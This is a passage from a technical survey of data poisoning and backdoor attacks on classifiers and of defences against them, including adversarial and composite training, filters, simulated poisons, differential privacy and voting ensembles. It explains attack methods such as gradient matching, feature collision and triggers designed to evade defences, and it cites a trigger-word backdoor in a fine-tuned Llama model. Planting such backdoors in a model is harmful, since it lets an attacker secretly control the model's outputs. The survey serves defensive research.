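where the mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Inside the patch, a value can change by the full brightness range, from 0 to 255. A blended trigger mixes the pattern into the whole image with a weight α:

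x̃ = (1 − α) · x + α · t.

The change is α(t − x), so no pixel value moves by more than α on the 0–1 scale. With α = 0.1, the limit is 25.5 levels on the 0–255 scale, more than three times a training budget of 8/255.

A blended trigger can therefore lie outside the ball too, but PGD can cancel much more of it than of a patch. Suppose brightness values are spread evenly over their range and the network detects a trigger by adding up the changes the trigger makes. PGD can then reduce the total by at most ε per changed value. The table compares a black-and-white 3 × 3 patch with a blended pattern on a CIFAR-10 image.

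| Trigger | Values changed | Average change | Cancelled at 4/255 | Cancelled at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 27 | 127.5 levels | 3% | 6% |
| Blended, α = 0.1 | 3,072 | 8.5 levels | 47% | 94% |

During training, PGD makes a faint trigger less useful to the network in two ways. On a poisoned image, the trigger helps to predict the label, so PGD raises the loss by weakening the trigger. On a clean image from another class, PGD can add a faint copy of the trigger, and the network learns to predict the correct label anyway. Neither has much effect on a patch trigger.

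### Higher attack success after adversarial training

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a backdoor easier to plant. They pasted a small pattern into the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left the labels correct. The pattern was 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet. They deliberately chose a weak attack, leaving out the adversarial perturbations that Turner and colleagues had added to the poisoned images, because these might have interfered with adversarial training.

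The training budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | PGD-AT | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | PGD-AT | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

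An attacker could also make the poison much less conspicuous. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after PGD-AT. At the 5% rate, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 31.1% of the time after ordinary training and 69.8% after PGD-AT. Placing the patch in a random corner of each image made little difference after PGD-AT, and the attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time.

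Certified training also made the backdoor attack more successful. Weng and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible pixel values through the network and trains on the worst output that the range allows. The resulting guarantee covers small perturbations but not a backdoor patch. On MNIST, attack success rose from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeded almost every time at a 5% poisoning rate, so they tested a 0.5% rate, where certified training raised success from 81.8% to 100%.

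They attributed this to the trigger itself being a robust feature, the kind that adversarial training makes a network rely on. They supported this explanation with saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network relied more on features a person would recognise.

One of their triggers, which set the blue channel to zero in a small region, fits this explanation only if "robust" refers to the size of the change. They describe it as non-robust because it carries little meaning for a person, yet attack success on CIFAR-10 still rose from 33.5% to 72.4%. Such a trigger can be robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, since PGD can't restore a blue value from 0 to 100 when it can add at most 8 levels.

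The correct labels probably also contribute. Turner and colleagues had to perturb their clean-label images so that the network would learn the trigger instead of the object. PGD-AT already makes every training image harder to classify, so the attacker has less to do.

### Effects on other backdoor defences

Weng and colleagues then tested two defences that look for poisoned training images by their unusual activations inside a network. On CIFAR-10, they compared a dirty-label attack on an ordinary network with their clean-label attack on an adversarially trained one. For each attack, they measured what share of the images removed by the defences were actually poisoned.

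| Defence | Attack and training | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Dirty-label, ordinary | 81.6% | 24.4% | 2.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Clean-label, PGD-AT | 50.1% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Activation clustering | Dirty-label, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 5.58% |
| Activation clustering | Clean-label, PGD-AT | 48.2% | 9.59% | 5.01% |

Both defences did about as well as chance against the clean-label attack. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is half of one class, so removing images at random from the target class would give 50%, 10% and 5%.

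Adversarial training appeared to help Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs a trigger from a trained network and then teaches the network to ignore it. On CIFAR-10, with a complex watermark as the trigger, the attack success rate after Neural Cleanse was 39.3% on the ordinary network and 1.2% on the adversarially trained one. Weng and colleagues suggest combining the two methods to resist both adversarial examples and backdoors.

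All these comparisons change the labels and the training method together, so they can't show how much of either effect comes from adversarial training. Clean-label poison may be harder to find in any network, because the poisoned images are correctly labeled.

### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

Gao and colleagues suspected that the earlier study had tested too narrow a range of perturbations. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several types and budgets of perturbation, including spatial perturbations, which move each pixel by its own small displacement instead of changing its brightness. The training procedure searches for the displacements that raise the loss most, and the budget limits how far their parameters may differ from the values that leave the image unchanged.

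The patch attack added a 3 × 3 checkerboard to 0.5% of the training images and kept their correct labels. The blended attack mixed a picture of the cartoon character Hello Kitty into 5% of the images and changed their labels.

| Trigger | Training | Natural accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.82% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞, 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | ℓ∞, 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
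| Patch | Spatial, 0.025 | 84.21% | 3.03% |
| Patch | Random spatial changes | 83.68% | 44.98% |
| Blended | Ordinary | 94.50% | 98.47% |
| Blended | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 87.17% | 4.56% |
| Blended | Random noise | 86.92% | 56.86% |

The patch attack's success rate rose with the ℓ∞ budget up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues would have predicted, then collapsed at 16/255. The calculation above doesn't explain the collapse, since PGD at 16/255 can still cancel only about an eighth of the patch. A defender who trained at 16/255 would also lose about 25 points of natural accuracy.

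Spatial training removed the same backdoor at less than half that cost. Gao and colleagues conjecture that small displacements distort the patch enough that the network stops relying on it. A checkerboard is especially fragile because moving the sampling point half a pixel, from the centre of a black square towards a white one, gives mid-grey, a change of about 127 levels. The same move across a smooth part of the object changes almost nothing. Large shapes such as the blended cartoon also survive small displacements, and spatial training left that attack at about 80% success.

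The random perturbations in the table lowered natural accuracy about as much as the adversarial ones but left much more of the backdoor in place. Searching for the worst perturbation therefore matters against backdoors, as it did against availability poisoning.

In 2023, Gao and colleagues published a journal version with more triggers and poisoning rates. Training at 8/255 almost eliminated blended backdoors with α up to 0.15 and greatly weakened them at 0.2. Defending against a faint sinusoidal pattern over the whole image required 12/255, which reduced natural accuracy to about 78%. For patches, a spatial budget of 0.025 or 0.05 was enough when the labels were correct. Dirty-label patches needed 0.075, and even that was not enough at a poisoning rate of 10%.

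### Composite training and its adaptive test

A defender rarely knows which kind of trigger to expect. Composite adversarial training, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2022, therefore applies both perturbations to every image:

1. With the weights fixed, find the small spatial distortion that raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD on the distorted image within an ℓ∞ budget.
3. Update the weights on the resulting image with its given label.

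The adversarial training used a spatial budget of 0.025 and an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The test covered seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, including three dirty-label patches at a 1% poisoning rate and WaNet, whose trigger subtly warps the image. Average attack success fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and the highest rate for any single backdoor after training was 5.48%. Natural accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%.

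Neural attention distillation, which repairs a network after training, had 88.20% accuracy and an average attack success rate of 7.77%, but it requires clean data. Anti-backdoor learning doesn't need clean data, but attacks against it succeeded 61.16% of the time on average, ranging from 0% to 98.83% depending on the trigger. Composite training was more dependable for someone with only a suspect dataset, though it lowered accuracy by about 13 points. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by almost 20 points, and attacks using a random blended pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

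In the journal version, replacing part of each adversarial perturbation with random noise recovers a little accuracy. A mix of 90% adversarial perturbation and 10% noise raised natural accuracy by one or two points and barely affected the backdoor's success rate. With only 60% adversarial perturbation, the defence failed in most cases. Gao and colleagues also found that composite training no longer fully removed patch backdoors at poisoning rates of 5% or 10%.

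The 2022 version also includes an adaptive attack, in which the poisoner perturbs 1% of the training images so that a network adversarially trained on them will assign triggered test images to the target class. The attack approximates the necessary perturbations by making the poisoned images produce training gradients similar to those that would teach the backdoor directly. The poisoner adversarially retrains their own network four times in the process.

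The adaptive attack reached at most 2.79% success against ℓ∞ training at 8/255, even when the poisoner's budget was 16/255. This is weak evidence of security, because a plain checkerboard patch made with no knowledge of the defence does far better against ℓ∞ training. The adaptive attack also reached only 48.68% against ordinary training at its largest budget, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard to solve well. They did not run it against composite training. An attacker who knew about composite training might try a larger patch of a single colour, which small displacements would change only at its edges.

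### Where the findings agree

Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete, and their own measurements support that description. Both groups tested small patches with correct labels and an ℓ∞ budget near 8/255, and they agree that the backdoor survives in that case, but they disagree about how far the result extends.

Whether adversarial training can make a backdoor attack more successful depends on whether the attack changes the labels of the poisoned examples. A weak clean-label attack often fails on an ordinary network, so its success rate has room to rise. A dirty-label patch usually succeeds almost every time already, so at worst adversarial training doesn't reduce its success. In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and adversarially trained at 8/255. Dirty-label patches still succeeded 100% of the time, while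 the success rate fell to 3.37% for a blended trigger with α = 0.1 and to 3.61% for WaNet.

The division into patches and whole-image triggers is only approximate. Weng and colleagues' clean-label triggers included a watermark, whose success rate on ImageNet rose from 13.4% to 46.8% under adversarial training. An imperceptible whole-image trigger can also survive. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents *Grond*, an attack that uses an adversarial perturbation towards the target class as its trigger. Adversarial training lowered its success rate only from 98.04% to 89.69% on a ResNet-18, and from 81.07% to 64.30% on DenseNet-121.

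A small change can therefore be hard to remove if, unlike an unrelated cartoon, it carries features of the target class. Two things make this result less damaging to the defence. The attacker also has control of the training process, which an ordinary poisoner lacks. And the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 88.56% natural accuracy, higher than the 82% to 85% that other groups report at 8/255, which suggests it was trained with a smaller perturbation budget.

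### A theory of when a backdoor is possible

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) traces dirty-label backdoors to a model's spare capacity. It defines memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that a class of models can label arbitrarily while still classifying normal inputs correctly. Images with a trigger form one such set.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has d inputs, but clean data vary in only s < d directions. The attacker chooses a trigger in one of the unused directions. A large weight on that direction changes the prediction on triggered inputs but not on clean ones. Manoj and Blum prove that if d is large enough compared with s, even a randomly chosen direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the clean data.

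Adversarial training can detect or prevent a backdoor if the learner knows which kinds of trigger are possible and includes them in the inner maximisation. Consider a poisoned training image of a stop sign with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". To fit the clean stop signs, the classifier must label them "stop" under every allowed trigger, including the square, but to fit the poisoned sign it must label it "speed limit". If the training set contains enough poisoned examples, no classifier available to the learner can do both, and the adversarial loss on the training data stays high. A high loss is therefore a warning of poisoning, and a low loss means that the classifier resists the backdoor. The proof also assumes, among other things, that some available classifier labels all the clean data correctly.

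A clean-label poison doesn't create this contradiction, because a stop sign with a square on it is still labeled "stop," as the clean signs are, so high loss would not expose it. But if the allowed perturbations include the trigger, a low adversarial loss still means that the trigger fails on nearly all the clean training images.

How well adversarial training removes a backdoor depends heavily on the type of perturbation. An ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 8/255 can't add a high-contrast patch, so adversarial training can reach a low loss while the backdoor remains. Spatial perturbations can't add the patch either, but they can damage it.

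*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) tests the idea with PGD. With ordinary training, the backdoor succeeded every time at all four poisoning rates. With PGD training, it succeeded between 0% and 5% of the time. The adversarial loss on the training set rose from 0.09 without poison to 0.13 at 5% poisoning and 0.41 at the highest rate. These results differ sharply from the patch results on CIFAR-10 and show that even plain PGD training can stop some dirty-label backdoors.

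The rise from 0.09 to 0.13 would be hard to recognise as a warning without a clean dataset for comparison. The signal would be even less clear on harder problems, where a network may fit perturbed images poorly for other reasons. For example, the narrow CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a high adversarial loss on its training images even though none of them were poisoned.

### Penalising the input gradient

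Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies a simpler relative of adversarial training. For a small ℓ2 budget,

max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂,

so adversarial training approximately penalises the length of the input gradient. Granziol instead adds the squared length to the training loss, multiplied by κ/2, where κ sets the strength of the penalty. This makes the model less sensitive to all small input changes, including those that a trigger relies on.

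For kernel regression, which Granziol uses as a model of very wide neural networks, the penalty provably reduces the model's capacity to fit the training data. Using it to weaken the poison therefore also makes the clean data harder to fit, and the experiments on deep networks show the same trade-off. The table gives results with 2% of the training images poisoned and data augmentation on.

| Penalty strength κ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
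|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% | 82.10% | 84.19% | 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% | 71.96% | 82.28% | 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% | 6.63% | 79.05% | 70.68% |

With the strongest penalty, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 90 epochs but was effective again after 450, so the penalty mostly delayed it. Granziol describes the resulting networks as the first known to be immune to data poisoning, which is hard to reconcile with the last row. The experiments also don't include PGD training, whose perturbations are large enough that the straight-line approximation can fail.

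### Defending against both attacks at once

Composite training was built to remove backdoors, and its ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 is too small to give much resistance to adversarial examples at 8/255. Zhao and Wressnegger wanted both kinds of protection. Their method exploits the fact that adversarial training fails against conspicuous triggers, by using the triggers' resistance to PGD-like attacks to find the poisoned images first:

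1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data for 20 epochs. It learns the backdoor.
2. Attack every training image with five steps of iterative FGSM at a budget of 2/255.
3. Discard the images whose predictions resist the attack. A conspicuous trigger ties an image so firmly to the target class that a small perturbation can't change its prediction.
4. Train a new network on the remaining images with PGD at 8/255.

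Most clean images remain, because an ordinary network is easy to fool on them. Images with faint triggers also remain, and the last step has to handle them. The table shows what each step handles on CIFAR-10, starting from a 10% poisoning rate. Trojan is another patch trigger, and the input-aware attack generates a different striped trigger for each image.

| Trigger | Attack success, PGD-AT alone | Poison left after filtering | Attack success, filter and ordinary training | Attack success, filter and PGD-AT |
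|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 0.13% | 4.53% | 1.26% |
| Trojan patch | 100% | 0.06% | 1.56% | 1.44% |
| Input-aware | 99.83% | 0.32% | 99.93% | 6.88% |
| Blended | 3.37% | 10.04% | 99.95% | 2.59% |
| WaNet | 3.61% | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.31% |

The filter alone stopped the two fixed patches, and PGD-AT alone stopped the blended trigger and WaNet. Stopping the input-aware attack required both. After filtering, about 130 poisoned images remained, which were enough to plant the backdoor in an ordinary network but not in an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training can therefore suppress even conspicuous triggers if very few poisoned images remain.

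Adding the filter to PGD-AT lowered the average success rate across seven backdoor attacks from 59.19% to 3.00%. Natural accuracy was 82.90% and robust accuracy 47.15%, about the same as without the filter. A defender who already planned to use PGD-AT could therefore add the backdoor protection with almost no drawback beyond the extra computation. A defender who doesn't need resistance to adversarial examples could get higher natural accuracy from specialised backdoor defences, although their protection varied more between triggers.

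The method came closest to failing when Zhao and Wressnegger raised the poisoning rate to 20%. The WaNet attack then succeeded 14.28% of the time, and natural accuracy fell to 72.17%. WaNet adds two decoy images for every poisoned one, so it had altered 60% of the training set.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a backdoored model after training, using the model's own adversarial examples, to defend against both kinds of attack.

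Most of these results come from small images, a common weakness in research on backdoor defences. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed 183 defences and found that more than 73% had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and few papers tested clean-label attacks. When they reran 16 defences, many that worked on small images failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor active or destroying natural accuracy. They did not include plain adversarial training. Gao and colleagues had tested composite training on ImageNet images, but from only ten classes.

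An adaptive attacker can also design a trigger to evade a joint defence. To defeat Zhao and Wressnegger's method, the trigger would have to be fragile enough at 2/255 to pass the filter in an ordinary network, yet robust enough at 8/255 for an adversarially trained network to learn it. Grond's trigger might meet both conditions because it carries features of the target class, but none of the seven attacks that Zhao and Wressnegger evaluated used a trigger of this kind.

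## Poisoning aimed at one input, and training on simulated poisons

The theorem of Tao and colleagues limits only the average error on clean data, so targeted poisoning, like backdoors, can succeed without exceeding that limit. A model that misclassifies only the poisoner's chosen image out of 10,000 test images has an error rate of 0.01%, which is within any realistic bound.

### Feature collision

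The dog-and-fish attack of Shafahi and colleagues works by feature collision. Let f(x) be the network's activations just before its last layer, t the target image, and b an ordinary image from the class the poisoner wants the target to receive. The poison is the image x that solves

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second term keeps the image looking like b, so an honest labeller gives it b's label.

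If the victim retrains only the last layer, f stays fixed, so that layer's flat boundary in feature space has to rotate to fit the poison's label. In the dog-and-fish test, one poison rotated it by 23 degrees on average. The setting favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training images to fit (1,801).

A victim who retrains every layer is harder to attack, because the early layers can change so that the poison's features move back to those of its own class, and the decision boundary barely rotates. In this setting, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target, to succeed up to 60% of the time. The attack also depends on knowing f. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) and a later attack, Bullseye Polytope, surround the target with poisons in feature space, which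 works more reliably on networks the poisoner hasn't seen.

### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, attacked victims who train from scratch. The most direct poison would be the target image itself with the wrong label y_adv. Training on it would follow the gradient g_t = ∇_θ L(θ, x_t, y_adv) and teach the model the wrong answer. A clean-label poisoner can't insert that image, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their gradients point in the same direction. If g_p is the sum of the poisons' gradients, the attack minimises

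B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

B is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The poisoner trains a clean network, selects images from class y_adv, and perturbs them for 250 steps, projecting them onto the ε-ball after each step. The procedure is close to PGD, with B in place of the loss. The poisoner repeats it from eight random starts and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest B.

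A small enough step against g_p lowers the loss for the wrong label whenever the angle is less than 90 degrees. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the alignment lasts throughout training and the steps are small enough, the victim's weights approach a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero. Lasting alignment is a strong assumption, because the poisoner matches gradients at only one set of weights. In their measurements, though, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data.

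With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, compared with 1.25% for feature collision. In another test, its success rate fell from 100% to 32.5% when the victim used random crops and flips, but rose to 91.25% when the attacker simulated them while making the poisons. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned at 8/255.

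### Why insensitivity to small changes should help

The attacker leaves the target unaltered but adds small perturbations to the poisoned training images, and the attack works only if these perturbations have large effects inside the network. For feature collision, suppose that no perturbation within ε moves the features of the base image b by more than K, and that the features of b and the target t are a distance D apart. By the triangle inequality, the poison's features stay at least D − K from the target's, so a network with a small K is hard to attack this way.

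A similar argument applies to gradient matching. For the last-layer weights that feed class c, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is (p_c − 1)·f(x) if c is the correct label and p_c·f(x) otherwise, where p_c is the predicted probability of class c. If a perturbation barely changes the features and the probabilities, it barely changes this gradient, so the poisoner can't turn the gradient towards g_t. Neither argument proves that adversarial training works, because adversarial training penalises changes in the loss and doesn't limit K directly.

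### A comparison with only the last layer retrained

In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021, revised 2022), Geiping, Fowl and colleagues tested several defences against Bullseye Polytope. The victim retrained the last layer of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned by perturbations of up to 16/255.

| Defence | Attack success | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.97% |
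| Random noise | 90% | 90.45% |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.94% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 91.34% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0% | 92.09% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 5% | 77.80% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 5% | 58.98% |

Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks, even at half the poisoner's budget, but it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points or more. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, the two activation-based filters from the previous section, did better with almost no loss of accuracy. This attack is well suited to filtering because its 500 poisons cluster around one target in feature space. The researchers also gave Spectral Signatures and Deep k-NN the exact number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know. Deep k-NN, introduced in *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), compares each image's label with those of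 its nearest neighbours in feature space.

Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so one success adds five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends to about 17% for no successes, 25% for one and 32% for two. Twenty trials are therefore too few to rank the defences that scored 0% and 5% by success rate, although they clearly differ in accuracy.

Every defence was tested on the same 20 cases, which makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on which targets were drawn. When Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching against aeroplane pictures, it succeeded 47.28% of the time on pictures that clean networks had classified correctly throughout training, and 93.83% of the time on pictures that the networks had often got wrong.

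### Training on simulated poisons

Geiping and colleagues proposed simulating a poisoner, instead of a test-time attacker, inside every training batch:

1. Split the batch at random, placing each image in the poison group with probability s. The remaining images are stand-in targets, since the defender doesn't know the real one.
2. Give the stand-in targets a false label, the most common label in the poison group.
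3. Hold the weights fixed and perturb the poison group for five steps, using gradient matching or another attack, so that training on it would push the stand-in targets towards the false label.
4. Put the two groups back together with their original labels, and update the weights on the result.

The defender simulates poisons with five steps, far fewer than the 250 a real poisoner takes. But the defender attacks the network's current weights, whereas the poisoner must use a substitute network and hope the poisons transfer.

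The ordinary objective, from earlier, is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the workshop version of the paper, Geiping and colleagues write the new one as

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x_p + Δ_p, y_p) + L(θ, x_t + Δ_t, y_t) ],

where Δ_p and Δ_t minimise A(x_p + Δ_p, x_t + Δ_t, θ) over S.

Here x_p is an image from the poison group, x_t is a stand-in target, and y_p and y_t are their true labels. A is the objective of whichever poisoning attack the defender simulates. For gradient matching, A is the mismatch B, and Δ_t is zero because the attack doesn't change the target. If A is instead minus the sum of the two losses, the formula becomes ordinary adversarial training, where each perturbation raises the loss on the image that carries it. With the new method, the defender chooses a perturbation for its effect on a different image.

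In the last-layer test above, training on simulated poisons with s = 0.75 reduced attack success to 10% and kept 88.64% accuracy, almost 11 points more than adversarial training at 8/255. The training took about 40 minutes, similar to adversarial training and five times as long as ordinary training. The attack succeeded much more often with smaller values of s, 70% of the time at s = 0.5 and 90% at s = 0.25, probably because a small poison group makes the simulated attack too weak.

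Plots of the feature space suggest how the defence works. Poisons no longer clustered around the target. When one did come close, the model assigned it the target's true class instead of its training label, as if it were a mislabelled image from that class.

### Results from scratch and against adaptive attackers

The defence worked against other attacks and training methods too. The last column of the table gives the results when the defender always simulated gradient matching, regardless of the actual attack. MetaPoison is an older attack that simulates a few steps of the victim's training.

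| Attack | Layers the victim trains | No defence | Same attack simulated | Gradient matching simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained model | 80% | 0% | 8.33% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Feature collision | Last only | 100% | 15% | 0% |

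A defender therefore doesn't have to guess the exact attack. The defense was weakest against the 2019 Convex Polytope attack, which still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 90%, with a standard error of 16 points. Training from scratch against gradient matching lowered natural accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% and took over four hours instead of 16 minutes.

Where possible, the attackers in these tests knew about the defence. The best strategy Geiping and colleagues found was to train the substitute network with the same defence and settings, then use it to make the poisons. If the victim started from a pretrained model, the attacker had that exact model. The researchers also tried running the defence's simulation while optimising the poisons, but this masked the gradients and weakened the attack. These are reasonable adaptive tests, but the defence's designers ran them, and an outsider might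 find a better strategy.

An adaptive poisoner can sometimes overcome ordinary adversarial training by adding adversarial noise while optimising the poisons, if the training budget is smaller than the poisoner's. The 5% success rate at 8/255 in the earlier table may therefore understate the risk.

### Simulated patches and data augmentation

The same idea applies to backdoors if the defender simulates triggers. Geiping and colleagues put a 4 × 4 patch on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all in the target class. The patch was either a noisy checkerboard or a small Firefox logo. The accuracy column is for the checkerboard.

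| Defence | Success, checkerboard | Success, logo | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.89% | 79.68% | 91.77% |
| Spectral Signatures | 68.62% | 83.93% | 77.31% |
| Activation Clustering | 79.72% | 86.84% | 81.06% |
| Simulated random-noise patches | 29.77% | 66.06% | 92.00% |
| Simulated optimised patches | 62.70% | 79.86% | 91.77% |
| Patches from other images | 25.80% | 25.62% | 91.41% |

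The two filters that had stopped Bullseye Polytope failed here. Pasting in 16 × 16 patches from other images in the batch worked best and needed no search for a worst case. Optimising the patches took six hours and barely helped. The researchers suggest that they chose a poor stand-in objective or should also have optimised where the patch goes.

Pasting in patches from other images and adjusting the labels to match is CutMix, a standard data augmentation. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, had already proposed CutMix and mixup as defences and tested them against adaptive poisoners. In *DP-InstaHide* (2021), CutMix reduced a patch backdoor's success rate from 98.3% to 14.1% when every image in the target class carried the patch, while mixup was ineffective in that case. CutMix is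 a sensible first defence against patches because it adds almost no overhead, but a backdoor that still succeeds 14% to 26% of the time is usable by an attacker.

### Differentially private training

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the model. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise before every update. A privacy budget sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller budget gives more privacy. Researchers also write this budget as ε, but it is unrelated to the ε that limits pixel changes.

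On images, this protection greatly reduced accuracy. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues could keep gradient matching's success rate below 15% only by losing more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the later last-layer test, the highest noise level tested reduced accuracy to 69.78%, yet Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time.

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report a better result for a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The poisoner inserted a trigger word into some of the 67,349 training texts and changed their labels.

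| Poisoned texts | No defence | Privacy budget 8 | Privacy budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points at a budget of 8 and 7.6 points at a budget of 1. The protection weakens as poisons are added because the limit applies to each example separately, so thousands of poisons that push in the same direction can outweigh it. The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured effect. To reduce the attack cost by a factor of τ, a poisoner must alter a number of examples equal to at least log(τ) divided by the privacy budget. At a budget of 1, a tenfold reduction takes at least 2.3 examples, so the theory rules out that reduction with one or two poisons but not with 67.

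### Voting among separately trained models

Partition aggregation gives a guarantee for each prediction. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. If the poisoner can't influence which part an example goes into, one poisoned example can change at most one vote. Suppose 30 of 50 models vote "fish" and 12 vote "dog", with ties going to "fish". Each poison can close the gap by at most two votes, by turning a "fish" vote into a "dog" vote, so no nine poisons can change the prediction, however they were made.

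Guaranteeing a prediction against the 500 poisons in the CIFAR-10 tests would require a gap of at least 1,000 votes, and so at least 1,000 models with an average of 50 training images each. Models trained on so few images are inaccurate. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) found that adding partitions reduced both targeted misclassification and accuracy. With its chosen number of partitions, targeted misclassification stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, but reached 28% when 40% was poisoned.

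*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partition aggregation as the leading certifiable defence against general poisoning. Its method improves the guarantee by calculating how many changed labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to flip the model's vote. With this method, ten partitions on CIFAR-10 tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median case, than 1,000 partitions did under the old method. The improved guarantee applies only to changed labels, so it doesn't cover feature collision or gradient matching.

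Voting often performs better in practice than it is guaranteed to. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), attacks on single language models succeeded 9% to 47% of the time when 10% of the preference data was poisoned. An ensemble of 20 models reduced this to between 0% and 3%. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to graph data.

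### Filters in newer tests

The 2026 paper *SAGE* compared filters on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons at 16/255 and 20 trials per attack. Its method compares each training image with 22 expert-verified images, 20 clean and two poisoned. EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest. The last two columns are for gradient matching.

| Filter | Success, Bullseye Polytope | Success, gradient matching | Poisons found | Images removed |
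|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95% | – | – |
| SAGE | 0% | 5% | 480 | 897 |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 10% | 39 | 225 |
| EPIC | 15% | 5% | 60 | 20,174 |

Deep k-NN stopped Bullseye Polytope every time here, but failed to stop it 75% of the time in the similar test by Geiping and colleagues. A filter's effectiveness evidently depends a lot on its settings. Deep k-NN also removed few of the gradient-matching poisons, so a defence may not need to find most poisons to work. EPIC discarded about 40% of the training set.

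All three filters reduced accuracy against gradient matching from about 95% to between 88% and 90%. Removing 225 of 50,000 images should hardly affect accuracy, so some of the drop probably comes from differences in training.

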